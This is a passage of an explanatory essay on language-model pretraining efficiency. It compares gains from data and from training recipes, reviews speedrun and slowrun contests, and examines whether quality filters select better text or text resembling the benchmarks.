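The new recipe adds four points on the old corpus and nothing on the new one. Yet the best additive formula, which assumes the recipe adds the same number of points on both corpora, predicts scores of 41, 43, 47 and 49 and explains 91% of the variance. Additive effects on scores correspond to multiplicative effects on compute only if scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the compute budget.

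What the shortfall means depends on what Patel and Han held fixed while measuring each multiplier. The joint gain compares the 2019 recipe on the 2019 corpus with the 2025 recipe on the 2025 corpus. Their written method doesn't specify the corpus behind the 3.7 or the recipe behind the 12.0. Each possibility implies different values for the missing comparisons:

| Held fixed for the separate multipliers | Recipe gain, old corpus | Recipe gain, new corpus | Corpus gain, old recipe | Corpus gain, new recipe |
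|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 versions | 3.7× | 1.25× | 12× | 4.1× |
| 2025 versions | 1.25× | 3.7× | 4.1× | 12× |

The gains from the new corpus and the new recipe overlap when 2019 versions are held fixed, so a developer who already has the new corpus gets little from the new recipe. When 2025 versions are held fixed, each change increases the gain from the other. The interaction is about threefold in both cases, nearly as large as the gain from the recipe.

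The Shapley split is the same in both cases. It assigns about a 7-fold gain to the corpus and about a 2.2-fold gain to the recipe, so data accounts for 72% of the joint gain. Data's share ranges from 52% to 92% depending on the order of the changes. These results still support the conclusion that data contributed more than recipes, but not the precise figure of two-thirds.

Patel and Han may also have compared recipes on a corpus from between the two dates, such as FineWeb-Edu. The table would not apply then, because neither multiplier would have to match a corner of the grid.

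The test could produce some of the overlap. For the gains to multiply fully, the 2025 pair would have to match the 2019 pair's best score with about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, enough to train a model with 44 million parameters. Models that small may do little better than guessing on many of the questions, however good their training text and recipe are.

By the square-root rule, the 12-fold gain from data cuts the tokens needed by a factor of only about 3.5, from 5.8 billion to 1.7 billion at the largest budget, and the 3.7-fold gain from recipes cuts them by a factor of 1.9. Ultra-FineWeb's classifier keeps only about one FineWeb token in 15, so it must filter about 25 billion tokens to produce 1.7 billion.

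### What small runs on easy tests leave out

The joint rate of 1.57 a year is well below Ho's pretraining estimate of about 3 a year, though just inside its 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. Patel and Han attribute the difference largely to gains their design could not detect.

Many recipe changes have little effect in small training runs. OLMo-2 normalises signals at extra points inside the network, which helps keep large runs stable, but small runs may be stable without this. Other changes save memory when the model is used or help with long documents, and neither benefit appears in a count of training computation.

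Patel and Han argue that new recipes helped mainly by making larger amounts of computation usable. FlashAttention, for example, uses memory more efficiently, and mixture-of-experts designs let developers build larger models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which supports the idea that small experiments undervalue some recipes. Patel and Han also suspect that large models don't need their data filtered as carefully, which would reduce the gain from better data at scale.

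The experiment may also understate how much data contributed in practice, because it excludes machine-written text, expert-written examples and most other new sources. Most of the corpora are selections from the same Common Crawl archive. Patel and Han call this the consumption of a finite stock, because there is a limit to how much better selection can improve the text.

The results also depend on which corpus represents each year. With a better 2019 corpus, the gains from later ones would have looked smaller. Another reason for caution is that, in experiments by Magnusson and colleagues, the corpus that worked best for small models was often not the best for a billion-parameter model.

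OLMES may be poorly suited to this purpose. *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations* compared two data mixtures and found that nine OLMES tasks plus MMLU seemed much less sensitive to the change than the Core score from DataComp-LM. An insensitive test makes estimates of a compute multiplier noisier, but not necessarily too low, because it may respond just as weakly to extra computation.

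A commenter on Patel and Han's post argued that they should have compared models by perplexity, the usual measure for pretraining. Patel and Han had ruled out loss on a single fixed text because the corpora differed. That is a good reason not to rank corpora by this loss, as Penedo and colleagues' mixed perplexity results for FineWeb-Edu illustrate.

The objection is much stronger for comparisons between recipes. When the corpus stays the same, its held-out text doesn't favor any recipe, and loss is less noisy than benchmark scores. NeoX is an example. A repeat of the experiment could compare recipes by loss on each corpus, compare corpora by loss on several unrelated texts, and report how much the results differ.

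### Changing the corpus in nanochat

The training corpus for nanochat, Karpathy's small language model, changed halfway through a publicly recorded series of improvements. Contributors try to match GPT-2's Core score of 0.2565 in the shortest training time on eight H100 processors. According to the project page, that time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours in March 2026 because of a switch from FineWeb-Edu to NVIDIA's ClimbMix.

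ClimbMix has 400 billion tokens. To build it, *CLIMB* grouped documents by meaning, then trained small models to search for the best mixture of groups.

Other things changed along with the corpus. The detailed notes in nanochat's *Leaderboard* show that the model shrank from 26 layers to 24 and that Karpathy trained a new tokenizer on the new text. He also raised the ratio of tokens to parameters from 8.25 to 9.5. The settings and step counts imply that training tokens fell only from 7.6 billion to 6.9 billion, while total computation fell by a factor of 1.37, the same factor as the time.

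An earlier 24-layer run on FineWeb-Edu allows a comparison at equal model size. It used about 8.8 billion tokens, 1.26 times as many as the ClimbMix run. But the batch size and numerical precision also changed between the two runs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus either.

The scores are noisy too. Karpathy repeated the ClimbMix run seven times and got scores from 0.251 to 0.268. Three were below GPT-2's score, and the average was just above it. A saving of around 1.3-fold from the corpus is plausible, but no leaderboard entry measures the corpus's effect alone.

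Karpathy's failed attempts to replace FineWeb-Edu may be more informative. Before ClimbMix, he tried FineWeb, DCLM and Olmo data, and each made results worse. Li and colleagues, using a larger model and much longer training, had found DCLM-Baseline far better than FineWeb-Edu on the same Core score. Scale may explain the reversal, or developers may have tuned nanochat's recipe to FineWeb-Edu. In the second case, the value of a corpus would depend on the recipe, as the gap between 44 and 15 also suggests.

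The next record came entirely from recipe changes that AI agents had found in experiments on a smaller model. The changes cut the time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on the same text and let Karpathy reduce the number of training tokens by a further 8%.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the *Modded-NanoGPT* contest (Jordan, 2024), improvements can't come from better data, because every contestant must use the same stream of training and test tokens. Contestants may change almost anything else. They train a small language model, which began as a copy of GPT-2's 124-million-parameter version, on eight H100 processors, and the fastest run to reach a loss of 3.28 or lower on held-out FineWeb text wins.

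Contestants have saved tokens as well as time:

| Stage | Time | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, May 2024 | 45 minutes | 10 billion |
| About October 2024 | under 20 minutes | 2.67 billion |
| Early 2025 | 3 minutes | 0.73 billion |

Within nine months, the number of tokens fell 13.7-fold and the training time fell 15-fold. *modded nanogpt*, a later copy of the project's page, still lists 0.73 billion tokens for a run of 2 minutes 20 seconds, so some later improvements may have shortened training without reducing the number of tokens. According to a METR note, the record had fallen to 1.43 minutes by March 2026, after 77 improvements by 36 contributors.

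The best-known improvement is Muon, an optimizer that evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Jordan estimates that Muon reduces the number of tokens needed by a factor of about 1.5 and adds less than 2% to the training time. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

The speedrun's 13.7-fold saving is far larger than the factor of 1.9 that corresponds to Patel and Han's gain from recipes, but the two are hard to compare. The speedrun's baseline used about 80 tokens per parameter, well past the usual optimum, where a modest improvement can save many tokens. Contestants also added parameters, for instance through extra tables of word representations that require almost no computation. They kept whatever changes worked for one model size and one loss target.

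Much of the speed-up came from catching up with existing research. METR used Claude Code to sort the records by the origin of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7 to the 31-fold speed-up, adapted techniques 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest only 1.6. The contest therefore started from an old recipe and covered several years of progress in its first few months.

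METR also cites analyses by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach that go back to the original 2019 GPT-2. Both find that the computation needed has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. This is faster than Patel and Han's 1.24 for recipes, but some of the gain may come from the training text, since OpenAI did not train the original GPT-2 on FineWeb.

Jordan acknowledges that some of the tricks probably won't work in larger models. In one test, he scaled the October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched GPT-2's HellaSwag score for $233, a 2.5-fold saving over Karpathy's $576. At the original size, the recipe was about 3.6 times as fast as the starting point. The gain at twelve times the size was therefore roughly two-thirds as large, although the two tests measured different things.

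A newer track of the contest comes closer to measuring data efficiency because it counts training steps instead of minutes. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting values and some other settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. A later post by Prime Intellect gives a baseline of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600. If each step used the same number of tokens, the baseline used about 1.27 times as much text as the human record.

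### Learning more from 200 million tokens

Speedrun contestants have no reason to reuse text, because training on new text works at least as well. Researchers who expect text to run out study a different problem, in which the corpus is small and computation is unlimited. They usually define data efficiency by the number of distinct tokens, regardless of how many times the model trains on them.

Kim and colleagues fixed a corpus of 200 million tokens from DataComp-LM and looked for the lowest loss that any amount of computation could buy. Their standard recipe already repeated the text and used the best model size they could find. They then estimated how much more text this recipe would need to match each improvement:

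| Recipe | Lowest loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Strong weight decay and many models averaged | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The last recipe uses an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same text whose predictions are averaged. Kim and colleagues suggest that ensembles help because each model picks up different features of the text. Their ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than they estimated a single model of unlimited size would.

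The losses of 3.43 and 3.17 are extrapolations. With strong weight decay, the loss of a single model fitted the formula 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions, so 3.43 is the limit for an infinitely large model. The ensemble loss of 3.17 comes from taking two such limits, one for the number of models and one for their size. The models that Kim and colleagues actually trained gave gains of 2.09-fold for one model and 3.75-fold for an ensemble of five.

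They repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens. As the corpus grew, the curves for the three recipes fell at almost the same rate, with exponents of 0.23 or 0.24. Two power laws that share an exponent and a limit stay a constant factor apart, so the saving should persist with larger corpora. But modern corpora are thousands of times larger than the largest they tested.

The saving takes a lot of computation. If each of the five models had 1.4 billion parameters and read the text 16 times, as the reported settings suggest, training them took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is 13 times Patel and Han's largest compute budget, for a corpus about a thirtieth of the size. Running an ensemble also takes a lot of computation, but Kim and colleagues avoided most of it by training one small model on the original text and new text written by an ensemble of eight. The small model kept 83% of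 the improvement.

They report a much larger gain, 17.5-fold, from a test on mathematical text. Starting from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, they trained an ensemble of eight models on 4 billion tokens. It averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. However, the single model used settings from an earlier paper. Reducing the batch size alone raised the score of a 4-billion-token run from 30.6% to 34.5%, so better settings might also have improved the 73-billion-token run and made the gain smaller.

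When a model is trained from scratch, batch size also materially changes how much it can learn from repeated text, according to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which finds that earlier studies gave batch size too little attention. The best results can require so many sequential updates that training takes impractically long even with unlimited processors.

### The NanoGPT slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turns this problem into a public contest. Contestants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. The main track has almost no limit on computation, while others allow 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on eight H100 processors.

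The contest began in February 2026 with a loss of 3.402. On the one-hour track, contestants reached 3.195 by late April through changes such as reshuffling the text before each pass and averaging the parameters from several points in training. On the unlimited track, averaging eight models produced the first large drop, to 3.264, and later changes lowered the loss to 3.001.

In a March post, Q Labs announced a tenfold gain in data efficiency. It reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens.

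Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised the figure to 12.9-fold. Instead of training every member of an ensemble from scratch, they repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate during one long run and save a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. Each new copy also learns to imitate the predictions of the one before. Finally, they use held-out text to decide how much weight each copy should get. These are their losses for a 1.8-billion-parameter model:

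| Method | Total passes over the text | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 3.802 | |
| One model | 4 | 3.365 | |
| Ensemble of eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | about 10× |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | about 12× |
| q0, largest run | 960 | 2.987 | about 12.9× |

The ordinary ensemble achieved most of the gain, and the new methods multiplied it by about 1.3. Measured by average accuracy on three benchmarks, the largest run was 16 times as data-efficient as the baseline. That estimate is less reliable, because the improvement over the ordinary ensemble was only 1.6 percentage points and each score has a standard error of about one point.

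The 12.9 is larger than Kim and colleagues' 5.17 partly because the baselines differ. Mandal and colleagues compare their models with a nanochat baseline, which Q Labs describes as trained on a single pass over the text, while Kim and colleagues' baseline was trained on text repeated as often as was useful. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeating text up to four times was nearly as good as using fresh text. If that holds here, simple repetition accounts for a factor of up to 4, and everything else for a little over 3.

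The text never changes, so these gains come from recipes alone. They suggest that recipes contributed little to data efficiency in the past partly because developers had plenty of web text and little reason to train models to learn more from each page. The slowrun's organisers make a similar point about the speedrun, where a time limit rules out any method that learns more by computing for longer.

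The savings also depend on counting only distinct tokens. Over 960 passes, the models in the largest q0 run trained on a combined 96 billion tokens, about 75 times the 1.29 billion distinct tokens that the baseline would need. Measured by total training tokens, the D in C = 6ND, they were far less data-efficient than the baseline.

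## Whether filters select better text or text that resembles the tests

Nearly every estimate of a filter's value, including Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data, comes from benchmark scores. Filters may raise these scores by selecting text that is better in general, so that a model learns more of everything from each token. Or they may select text that resembles the benchmarks, so that a model learns the tested material sooner but other material no faster, or more slowly.

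If filters select better text, loss should fall on many kinds of text, and scores should rise on tests unrelated to the filter. If they select text that resembles the tests, loss should fall mainly on text like the tests and might rise elsewhere. The gains should also shrink on unfamiliar tests, and when every model is trained for the test first. The perplexity results for FineWeb-Edu seem to fit the second explanation better, since filtering made the model better at predicting research papers and worse at predicting Reddit posts. But both explanations could be partly right.

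### How a classifier ranks pages

Many filters are classifiers that learn to tell a set of good examples from ordinary web pages. It seems natural to assume that they select the pages most like the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only half true. An ideal classifier gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

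where p_good(x) is the page's likelihood among the good examples and p_web(x) is its likelihood in the web pool. The score depends only on the ratio of the two, so a page can score highly either because it is common among the good examples or because it is rare on the web.

Suppose plain news reports make up 10% of the good examples and 10% of the web, while worked answers to questions make up 2% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. The ratio is 1 for news reports and 20 for worked answers, which gives scores of 0.50 and 0.95. A strict filter would keep the worked answers and drop the news reports, even though news reports are five times as common among the good examples.

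Nait Saada and colleagues tested the consequences on models with 350 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens from a large web corpus. They built filters from several sets of good examples, including OpenOrca (machine-written answers to instructions), KnowledgePile (web text on specialised subjects) and the questions in ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC school science test. For each filter, they varied the fraction of web text kept, always keeping enough to avoid repeating text during training.

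Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filters became stricter, although a filter based on mathematical web pages did worse at its strictest setting. Loss on the good examples, however, fell and then rose for every set except ARC-Easy. Models trained on text from the strictest OpenOrca and KnowledgePile filters predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did.

The likelihood ratio explains the U-shape. Mild filtering removes junk, but strict filtering also removes good text of the kind common on the web. To check this, the team split KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter tightened, loss on the highest-scoring group kept falling, while loss on the lowest-scoring group rose sharply. The high-scoring groups were also closer in content to ARC-Easy.

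Importance sampling tries to match the good examples as a whole. With OpenOrca as the target, it gave lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but also lower benchmark accuracy.

In another experiment, OpenOrca was too small to train on, so the researchers used the 20% of web text that scored highest against it as their "high-quality" set. They then trained a second classifier on that set and kept the top 1% of its selections. A model trained on that 1% scored 53.8%, while one trained on the "high-quality" set scored 50.1%. The experiment compares a strict filter with a loose one, so it doesn't show that filtered web pages beat text that people have carefully chosen or written.

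### Whether clean text helps with dirty text

Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a demanding test of general quality. They call a clean corpus better conditioned than a dirty one if a model trained on the clean corpus predicts the dirty corpus better than a model trained on the dirty corpus does. This could not happen with perfect training, because no other training text would give better predictions of the dirty corpus than the dirty corpus itself. In practice, clean text can be so much easier to learn from that this outweighs the mismatch between the training and test text.

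They first tried the test on corpora in which they had shuffled the words of some documents. Models trained on corpora with fewer shuffled documents usually predicted the more heavily shuffled corpora better than models trained on those corpora did. The main exception was the corpus with no shuffled documents. So the test can detect differences in quality when they are obvious.

The OpenOrca filter failed the test because its scores did not rank the corpora in any such order. When the team divided the web text into separate bands by score, the middle bands did best. Models trained on the middle bands predicted the bottom 30% of the text better than models trained on that bottom 30%, but they also predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5%.

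This result supports both explanations, each for a different part of the filtering. Removing the worst pages seems to help with everything, as we would expect if filters select better text. Removing average pages too, so that only the top-ranked ones remain, raises benchmark scores without making the text better to learn from in general. The distinction matters for corpora such as DCLM-Baseline, whose final filter keeps only a tenth of the documents.

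The test may be too strict, though. Few people need a model to predict spam or menus well, so a filter could fail the test and still improve the model's performance on everything that matters to users. The models were also small, and most of the accuracy figures come from a single benchmark.

### Rewriting a page to raise its score

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether educational classifiers, which are meant to judge what a page teaches, also respond to how it is written. They had a large language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Three classifiers then scored both versions from 0 to 5. Rewriting raised the average score from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and from just under 1.2 to about 1.6 with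 two classifiers from NVIDIA.

Rewriting moved about 6% of the pages from below FineWeb-Edu's threshold to above it. This is a large shift because the filter normally keeps less than a tenth of FineWeb's tokens. In a separate sample covering 26 subject areas, rewriting raised the average score in all of them.

The classifier's scores are generous partly because it imitates a language model's grades, which are generous too. When students graded 100 pages using the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the difference may be smaller on typical pages.

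The experiment shows that style affects the score, but not that the classifiers are wrong to respond to it. Rewriting can turn a cluttered page into clear prose, and Kang and colleagues found that rewritten pages make good training text when mixed with ordinary ones. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't train models on the pages that rewriting had pushed over the threshold, so we don't know whether those pages would have been worse training text than the rest.

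### Test questions hidden among web pages

A more direct way to check for resemblance is to give the classifiers actual test questions. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025, *Gaperon*) did this while building a family of French and English models at Inria, a French research institute. They hid 35 questions with their answers among 99,965 FineWeb pages. Fifteen were from MMLU, ten from GSM8k and ten from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

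The DataComp-LM classifier ranked all 25 MMLU and GSM8k questions in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked such questions highly, though less consistently. The Gaperon team's classifier did not rank them especially highly. It was trained on grades for accuracy, clarity, grammar, depth and general usefulness, with no special emphasis on teaching or on questions and answers.

Filters can therefore increase the share of leaked test questions in the training text. If a filter keeps only the top 5% of web pages, and a page containing a test question is among them, that question's share of the corpus rises about 20-fold. Godey and colleagues found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in the training text of OLMo-2, which includes DataComp-LM data, but only 1% in the training text of the first OLMo. Some of the matches are generic phrases such as "Which of the following statements is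 true?"

The leaks probably explain little of the filters' benefit. OLMo-2 7B scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the others, but all ten models in the comparison had a gap between 3.8 and 8.5 points, so the matched questions may be easier. When Li and colleagues removed matching passages from DCLM-Baseline, scores also rose slightly. The high ranking of test questions is more important as evidence that the classifiers favour pages with a similar form, whether or not any question has leaked.

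Selecting data for a broader idea of quality seems to have lowered the finished Gaperon models' benchmark scores. An 8-billion-parameter version scored 51.9% on MMLU, compared with 62.8% for OLMo-2 7B. But a larger model rated a later version above both OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1 at continuing recent research abstracts. The models differ in many other ways, though, and the Gaperon team lists several training choices that may have reduced its scores.

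In a more informative controlled comparison, they trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens from each of four corpora and averaged their scores on five English tests. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on the top 10% of pages ranked by the team's own classifier scored highest. A filter can therefore raise benchmark scores without favouring pages that look like test questions.

Filters can also favor text that resembles the tests in topic. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages by topic and format and examines how quality filters change the mix. Godey and colleagues cite this work as evidence that much of FineWeb-Edu's advantage comes from favoring subjects close to the benchmarks, such as science and academic writing. But combining a better mix of topics and formats with a quality filter could give the benefits of both, so the filter must do more than change the mix.

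HellaSwag gives a rough idea of how much familiarity with a test's sources can raise scores. Some of its questions come from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles that is probably common in web corpora, and the rest come from video descriptions. OLMo-2 1B beat the 1.5-billion-parameter Gaperon model by 18.6 points on the WikiHow questions and by 10.9 points on the video questions. Familiarity with WikiHow may explain the 7.7-point difference between those leads, but much of OLMo-2's advantage must come from something else.

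### Choosing text for its closeness to the tests

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a team at Apple explicitly aimed to select text that resembled the tests. They compared 10 million web pages with questions from the training portions of ten common benchmarks. For each question, they ranked all the pages by similarity, and they scored each page by its best rank across all the questions. They then trained a fastText classifier to predict which pages were in the top tenth and used it to select 10% of the tokens in a much larger pool.

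Across more than 500 training runs, training on text chosen by the best existing filters took 1.8 to 2.8 times as much computation as this method to reach the same average score, and training on unfiltered text took 4.7 times as much. Leaked answers don't explain the gain, because removing passages that matched the tests changed the average score by only 0.2 points.

The gain from filtering depended heavily on the test. On one pool, the compute multiplier over unfiltered text was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, 5.2 for MMLU and 1.8 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word refers to. The same corpus could therefore appear ten times as efficient as unfiltered text or less than twice as efficient. The Apple team suggests that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular pages, as school science is, and least when models can learn a skill from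 almost any text.

They also selected pages for one test at a time and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens of each selection. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Pages selected for | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 81.1 | 58.4 | 48.1 | 81.0 | 25.7 |
| HellaSwag | 74.1 | 61.5 | 28.7 | 82.0 | 15.6 |
| MMLU | 78.6 | 50.8 | 53.0 | 74.1 | 25.3 |
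| TriviaQA | 76.6 | 50.4 | 42.2 | 75.1 | 48.8 |
| All ten tests | 79.7 | 59.9 | 48.9 | 81.3 | 40.4 |

Pages selected for a test generally gave the best results on that test and sometimes gave poor results on others. The model trained on pages selected for HellaSwag did little better than guessing on MMLU, while the one trained on pages selected for MMLU got more than half of the questions right. If quality were a single property of text, one selection would have been best, or nearly best, on every test.

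Selecting for all ten tests together avoided most of these trade-offs within the ten, but not outside them. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens of each selection and tested it on 39 further benchmarks:

| Pages selected for closeness to | Ten standard tests | 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| The ten standard tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| The 39 other tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |
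| DataComp-LM's good examples | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The selection that did best on the standard tests did worst on the others, as would be expected if it favored text that resembles the standard tests. DataComp-LM's filter looks more general by comparison, but it had some advantage because the 39 tests come from the suite that its makers assembled for their own competition.

### Giving every model the same preparation

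Models can also do better on a test because their training data included more tasks of that kind. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It differs from cheating because a developer can add questions similar to those on a test without including any from the test itself. A developer can also do it unintentionally by choosing the corpus that gives the best benchmark scores.

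They compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them by whether training took place before or after November 2023. Around that time, developers had begun to report putting instructions and answers into their pretraining text. To compare models trained with equal computation, the researchers fitted the formula

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is training computation, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ measures how much higher newer models score with the same computation.

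They then gave every model the same preparation and tested it again. For multiple-choice tests, this meant three passes over about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks, or 30 million tokens. For mathematics, it meant three passes over about 600,000 problems. The gaps between newer and older models, in percentage points, were:

| Test | Before preparation | After preparation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
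| GSM8k | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. Older models improved a lot with practice, while newer ones improved little, as if they had already practiced.

Changing the form of the questions had a similar effect. ARC and HellaSwag normally require a model to judge which answer is the most probable continuation, without seeing a list of lettered options. Newer and older models did about equally well in that form, and the newer models moved ahead only when the researchers listed the options. When the researchers removed the list from MMLU, the newer models' lead shrank to 0.8 points. The newer models had mostly become better at multiple choice. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for their lead, because they should help in either form.

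By the researchers' measure, equal preparation reduced the apparent progress per unit of computation since November 2023 to about a sixth of its original size. Differences between model families shrank too. Before preparation, Qwen 1.5 was well ahead of Llama 2, and no Pythia model did better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same trend. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that "higher quality" corpora such as DCLM-Baseline may owe much of their success to containing more text like the test task.

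This is the strongest evidence for resemblance in historical trends, because a model can learn how to answer multiple-choice questions from 30 million tokens of practice, but it can't learn much of the knowledge that MMLU covers. If the newer models had learned more from their text, they should have stayed ahead.

The suggestion about DCLM-Baseline is less secure. The newest models in the study, such as Llama 3 8B and Qwen2, came out at about the same time as FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline or earlier, so the comparison provides little evidence about those corpora. Developers of newer models also tended to train small models for longer than is efficient, which should have made them perform worse than older models at equal computation. They matched the older models instead, so there may have been some real progress in recipes or text that the comparison doesn't show.

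### Gains that carry over to other tests

Defenders of filtering can reply that resembling benchmarks is part of what makes text good. People want models to answer questions, explain things and solve problems. Benchmarks represent these tasks imperfectly, but much better than the average web page does. A filter that favours clear explanations would then raise benchmark scores and also make the model more useful.

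The best support for this reply comes from the Apple team's selection of text for the 39 other tests. This selection didn't use the ten standard tests, yet it did as well on them as DataComp-LM's filter, whose makers had used several of them to guide their choices. Training on unfiltered text from the same pool gave an average score of 63.3 on the ten tests. Selecting for the other 39 raised this by 1.7 points, and selecting for the ten themselves raised it by 3.2. So selecting without the ten tests achieved about half of the gain on this pool, and about two-thirds on a second pool.

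The variety of tests seems to have mattered. Selecting text for up to five of the 39 tests barely improved scores on the ten standard tests, but scores rose steadily as the number grew beyond five. This is easier to explain if informative text improves scores across the tests than if each test benefits only from its own kind of page.

There also seem to be many ways to assemble a useful corpus. DataComp-LM's filter and the selection for the 39 tests led to almost identical scores on both groups of tests, although they agreed on only 32% of the pages.

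A filter trained on some languages can also work on another. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained one classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic text and another on French, then used each to filter French web pages. They trained a billion-parameter model on each selection, and the one trained on the Nordic classifier's selection had higher average accuracy on French tests. That classifier can't have learned to recognise typical French phrases, so it must have learned something more general.

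The classifiers could still be detecting the form of a test question, since their examples of good text included translated MMLU questions and other sets of questions and answers. Turki and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the classifiers detect meaningful content or formatting that is similar across languages.

Any claim based on better scores on an unfamiliar test has the same problem. Godey and colleagues deliberately trained some of their models on the test sets of common benchmarks, then evaluated them on four held-out tests. When test sets made up 16% of the final training mixture, the score on CareQA, a medical exam, rose from 39.4% to 56.3%, while the other three scores changed by less than two points. The CareQA gain was larger than most filters produce on any test, even though training on test sets does not select better text.

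Familiarity with the multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation, since HellaSwag and MMLU both use it and pages selected for one were of little use for the other. A better experiment would combine two of the methods above by training models that differ only in how their data was filtered, giving each the same 30 million tokens of practice questions, and then comparing their scores. Any remaining advantage would be hard to attribute to familiarity with the format.

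## How the benefit of filtering changes with scale

Filtering leaves less text to train on, whether the filter selects better text or text that resembles the tests. This has little effect on small experiments, because a short training run uses only a fraction of even a strictly filtered corpus. In a large run, the developer may have to repeat the selected pages or loosen the filter.

Filtering can leave too little text to train a large model. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from Ai2, reports that simple rules alone removed 76% of the pool. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, but a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Many documents in DCLM-Baseline are also near-copies of each other. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that near-duplicates made up 33% of a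 small version of the dataset and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many web files.

### What repeated text is worth

The standard estimate of the value of repeated text comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models on parts of C4, with up to 9 billion parameters and as many as 1,500 epochs. They then replaced the number of tokens in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss with an effective number:

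D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The fit gave an R* of about 15, which implies these values:

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text | Average value of a token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 × U | 93% |
| 10 | 7.8 × U | 78% |
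| 16 | 10.5 × U | 66% |
| 100 | 16 × U | 16% |

The first few repeats of a corpus are nearly as good as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained on 178 billion new tokens. But no number of passes can make a corpus worth more than about 16 times its size in new text.

The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition. Under it, extra passes over the data can stop helping but never raise the loss, whereas in some real runs, such as those with 44 passes, the loss started to rise partway through training.

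Muennighoff and colleagues also tested whether filtering is worth the repetition it causes. They kept the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and training on it for almost two passes improved benchmark scores. Removing duplicates left only enough text for a quarter of the run and did not improve scores. They recommended using filters only on noisy corpora.

### A filtering law from image models

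In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) argued that choosing a good filter requires knowing the computing budget. They studied models that learn to match pictures with captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs. A popular filter kept the 10% of pairs whose captions best matched their pictures.

When training covered 128 million samples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million samples, training on the unfiltered pool gave higher accuracy. By then, each pair had been used about 35 times in the filtered run, compared with three or four times in the unfiltered run.

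Their law starts from the usual power law, in which error falls as n^b, where n is the number of samples and b is negative. Better data has a more negative b. Each repeat then weakens b, so that on pass k it is

b_k = b × (1/2)^((k − 1)/τ)

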